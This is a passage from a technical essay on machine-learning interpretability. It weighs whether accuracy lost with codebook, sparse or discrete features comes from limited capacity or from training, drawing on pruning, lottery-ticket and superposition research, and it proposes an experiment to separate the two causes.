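Another apparent gain from capacity, on Wikipedia text, may come mostly from training. Splitting each MLP block's output into 16 parts, each with its own codes, raised next-token accuracy by six points. But Tamkin and colleagues also trained the split version's codes with a learning rate ten times higher, and they report that this alone improved its accuracy by 4–5%. If they mean percentage points, as seems likely, the learning rate accounts for most of the gain. The undivided version used the ordinary rate, so its poor result may partly reflect a poorly chosen learning rate.

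### The same codebooks from different starting points

Keeping the codebooks the same and changing the starting point isolates the effect of training more directly. Tamkin and colleagues did this with codebooks on the attention heads only. They also froze the pretrained network and trained just the codes.

| Task | Pretrained start | Random start | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine (permitted moves) | 96.39% | 52.35% | 58.48% |
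| Children's stories (next token) | 57.91% | 55.67% | 47.08% |
| Wikipedia (next token) | 46.16% | 38.53% | 31.22% |

In each row, the networks trained from pretrained and random starts have the same design, so any gap between them must come from training. The gap is 44 points on the state machine, 8 on Wikipedia and only 2 on the children's stories, where the model has a single layer.

However, the pretrained models also had more training. The Wikipedia model had trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, before the codebooks were added. It then trained on about 490 million tokens of Wikipedia (20,000 steps of 24 passages, each 1,024 tokens long). The randomly started model had only those 490 million tokens to learn both English and its codes. An ordinary model trained from scratch on the same articles would show how much of the gap comes from the missing pretraining, but the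 paper doesn't include one.

The state machine is better evidence because the ordinary transformer also learned this task from random weights, reaching 96.77% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues report training these models for 20,000 steps. If that includes the codebook model trained from random weights, it reached barely half the ordinary model's accuracy in the same number of steps. The pretrained version may have had twice as many steps in total, and the randomly started model might have caught up with more training.

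Tamkin and colleagues also say they didn't exhaustively tune these comparisons. The learning-rate result shows that tuning can add several points, which is enough to matter in the Wikipedia comparison. It would be surprising if tuning explained all 44 points on the state machine.

### What dense training finds that sparse training misses

Pruning researchers made a cleaner version of this comparison years earlier, with sparse weights instead of discrete features. Pruning removes the smallest weights from a trained network. It can often remove over 90% of the weights without hurting accuracy, so the small network that remains has enough capacity. But a network with the same connections usually ends up less accurate when trained from scratch.

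Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception. They trained a dense network, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their original random values and retrained the smaller network. On small image tasks, networks with at most 10–20% of the weights matched the dense network's accuracy and learned at least as fast. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same connections new random values, the networks did much worse. In a small digit classifier, accuracy began to fall with 21% of the weights left when the starting values were new, compared with 2.9% when they were the original ones.

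"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" calls the successful small networks "winning tickets" and offers an untested conjecture about why dense networks are easier to train. A dense network contains a huge number of smaller ones. For example, there are over 17 trillion ways to choose ten connections from 100. Some of the smaller networks are therefore likely to have lucky starting values, and the conjecture is that gradient descent finds and trains those.

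The method requires training the dense network first, so it doesn't save that computation. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open issues.

Resetting the weights wasn't enough on a larger task. Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (*The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, 2019) studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They kept only the connections that pruning had left and trained them from both their original starting values and new random ones. Neither starting point led to a network as good as the one pruning had produced.

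They then measured the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the pruned solution. The loss fell all the way, even when the path used only the surviving connections, so there was a downhill route that gradient descent didn't take. One reason may be that the route began with a long flat stretch, while gradient descent follows the steepest direction at each step.

The researchers also tried to connect the poor solution to the good one. With only the surviving connections, every path they found had to climb over a barrier. When they allowed the other connections to become non-zero along the way, they consistently found paths with much lower loss. A small example shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the loss for two weights is

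$$L(u,v)=(u^2+v^2-1)^2+\tfrac14(1-u)$$

and $v$ must be 0 in the finished network. With $v$ fixed at 0, there is a poor solution near $u = -1$, with a loss of about 0.5, and a good one near $u = 1$, with a loss of about 0. Moving between them means passing through $u = 0$, where the loss is 1.25, so gradient descent stays stuck. If $v$ can vary, the weights can go around the circle $u^2+v^2=1$, and the loss falls steadily from 0.5 to 0. At the end, $v$ is 0 again. The finished network is just as sparse, but it needed the extra weight to get there.

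Evci and colleagues suggest that pruning works because it removes dimensions slowly, which keeps training from getting stuck early. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers also start dense, but they only partly support this explanation, since some schedules that added sparsity quickly worked nearly as well as slow ones.

Capacity also matters in the ResNet results. Pruning 80% of the weights had almost no effect on accuracy, but pruning 98% lowered it to 69%. A better method might recover some of the lost accuracy, though at some point too few weights remain to recover all of it.

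All of this evidence is about connections, and discrete features have the additional problem that their gradients are zero or biased. The pruning results support starting dense as a general strategy, but they don't show how much of the performance lost by using a codebook it would recover.

### Is the loss of features intrinsic?

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that no training method would prevent features from dying when activations are very sparse, because the loss is intrinsic to the compression. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to a network that compresses and rebuilds simple images, then lowered the number of active features from 500 to 50 over 50 passes through the data. The share of dead features rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites (white shapes on black) and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D (coloured 3D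 scenes). Replacing top-k selection with a penalty on activity led to even more dead features. Another 100 passes revived none of the dead features on dSprites and about 3% on Shapes3D.

Limited capacity seems an unlikely explanation. Choosing 50 features from 8,192 can carry about 436 bits, even ignoring their strengths, and 20 bits are enough to identify any of the 737,280 images in the dSprites dataset. The reconstruction error also stayed stable as features died, which suggests that the network didn't need them.

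Longer training is a weak test too, because dead features receive no gradient. The researchers raised the biases of inactive features, but they gave dead features new starting weights only when more than half of all features were dead, so this step probably never ran on dSprites. Their counts of features that specialise in one property are also inconsistent. For dSprites with 50 active features, one table lists 1,188 and another lists 328. The second table lists 1,188 for 500 active features instead. The experiment shows that standard remedies can fail, which is a training problem, but it provides little evidence of a fundamental limit.

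### How many features a layer can compute

Theory about computing in superposition gives a stronger argument that some drop in performance is unavoidable. A layer may have enough units to store its inputs but too few to compute everything later layers need.

Suppose a layer must work out, for every pair of on/off features, whether both are on. One unit can do this for one pair by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. With 1,000 features, a network with a separate unit for each pair needs 499,500 units.

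*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number of units can grow much more slowly if only a few features are on at a time. Each unit reads a random subset of the features and turns on if at least two of them are on. The next layer computes whether A and B are both on by averaging all the units that read both. If A and C are on but B is off, a unit that reads all three wrongly outputs 1. But most units that read A and B don't read C. If one in 20 does, the average is 0.05, close to the correct answer of 0.

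Such small errors would build up over many layers, so the researchers add layers that correct them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with layers $d$ units wide can then imitate a circuit of on/off gates about $d^{1.5}$ wide. For 1,000 units, that would be roughly 32,000 gates per layer. But the ignored factors can be huge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the logarithmic factor in one of these results is about 25 billion for a million features. They also note that the argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch.

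Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit in the other direction by counting. A network that computes $m$ outputs must have weights that specify which output goes where. There are $m!$ possible orders, so a design that can produce all of them needs about $m\log_2 m$ bits in its weights. (Ten outputs have 3,628,800 orders, which takes 22 bits.) A layer with $n$ units has about $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, then

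$$m\log m\lesssim n^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\lesssim \frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

For 1,000 units, this limit is about 100,000 features, ignoring constants. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a design that must handle every order, so a particular function could need much less.

If each feature has to have its own unit, a layer of 1,000 units computes only 1,000 features. Forcing features apart therefore reduces capacity at a given width. A wider network can make up for this, and it need not have more non-zero weights, because the limit on capacity depends on the total information in the weights. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that wider transformers with the same number of non-zero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also cites a 2025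 result by Kong and colleagues in which reducing interference between features improved performance at a fixed number of weights.

The features in these proofs are already on or off, so the theory gives a reason why using a separate unit for each feature would reduce capacity, but not why making features discrete would. Codebooks limit how many codes can be active at once, but they don't require separate units, since the layer adds up code vectors that can overlap. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may also need features with more than two values, which their results don't cover.

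### When the loss prefers another solution

These proofs show that good weights exist, but training might not find them. Encouragingly, Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all the pairwise answers readable. Training may only have to pick out something useful that is already there, as in the lottery ticket hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 units had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When trained on a higher power of the error, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 units and each unit served 10 to 12 features.

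The network had the same capacity each time, so the loss determined which solution it reached. Suppose the network can either ignore one of two features, with errors of 1 and 0, or share its units between them, with errors of 0.8 on both. Ignoring one gives a lower loss under squared error (1 against 1.28), but sharing gives a lower loss under the fourth power (0.82 against 1). A better optimiser wouldn't help someone who wanted the shared solution under squared error, because that solution has the higher loss.

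The same could happen with readable features. If a messy solution has a slightly lower loss than a clean discrete one, training that avoids the clean solution is working correctly. To get the clean solution, people would then have to change the loss rather than the training method, for example by adding a penalty.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate training from capacity, researchers need a task with a known discrete solution. The state machine is a good candidate because people know which features the network needs. An experiment could go like this:

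1. Set the weights of a codebook network by hand so that it solves the task. This proves that the codebooks have enough capacity. If nobody can do it, use a smaller machine.
2. Train the same network from random weights, with the codebooks in place from the first step.
3. Train it from random weights without codebooks, add them partway and continue.
4. Start from the hand-set weights, add noise and train from there.
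5. Train an ordinary network without codebooks for comparison.

Every run should use the same total computation, including the dense phase and the comparison of activations with codes. Each method should get the same number of attempts at tuning the learning rate and be run from several random starts.

If the dense start succeeds and the discrete start fails, the failure comes from training, and a dense start prevents it. If only the noisy hand-set weights lead back to the solution, neither method can find it from far away. If training moves away from the hand-set solution even with little noise, the cause is the loss function or the biased gradients. Capacity can't explain any of these failures, because the hand-set network already solves the task.

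A second set of runs could vary the number of active codes without changing the capacity. Choosing one code from 10,000 gives 10,000 possible outputs, and choosing two from 142 gives 10,011. If the two-code version does much better, the advantage must come from something other than capacity, such as smaller gradient errors or more useful ways of combining codes. The researchers could also shrink the codebooks until the network can no longer tell all 100 states apart, which would show the effects of a real shortage of capacity.

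Nobody can set a language model's weights by hand, so on ordinary text researchers can only narrow down how much of the accuracy loss comes from limited capacity. The codebooks can do at least as well as the best result from any training method. With 8 codes per attention head, the larger Wikipedia model lost 3.8 points of accuracy, so limited capacity can explain a loss of at most 3.8 points, and every improvement in training would lower that limit.
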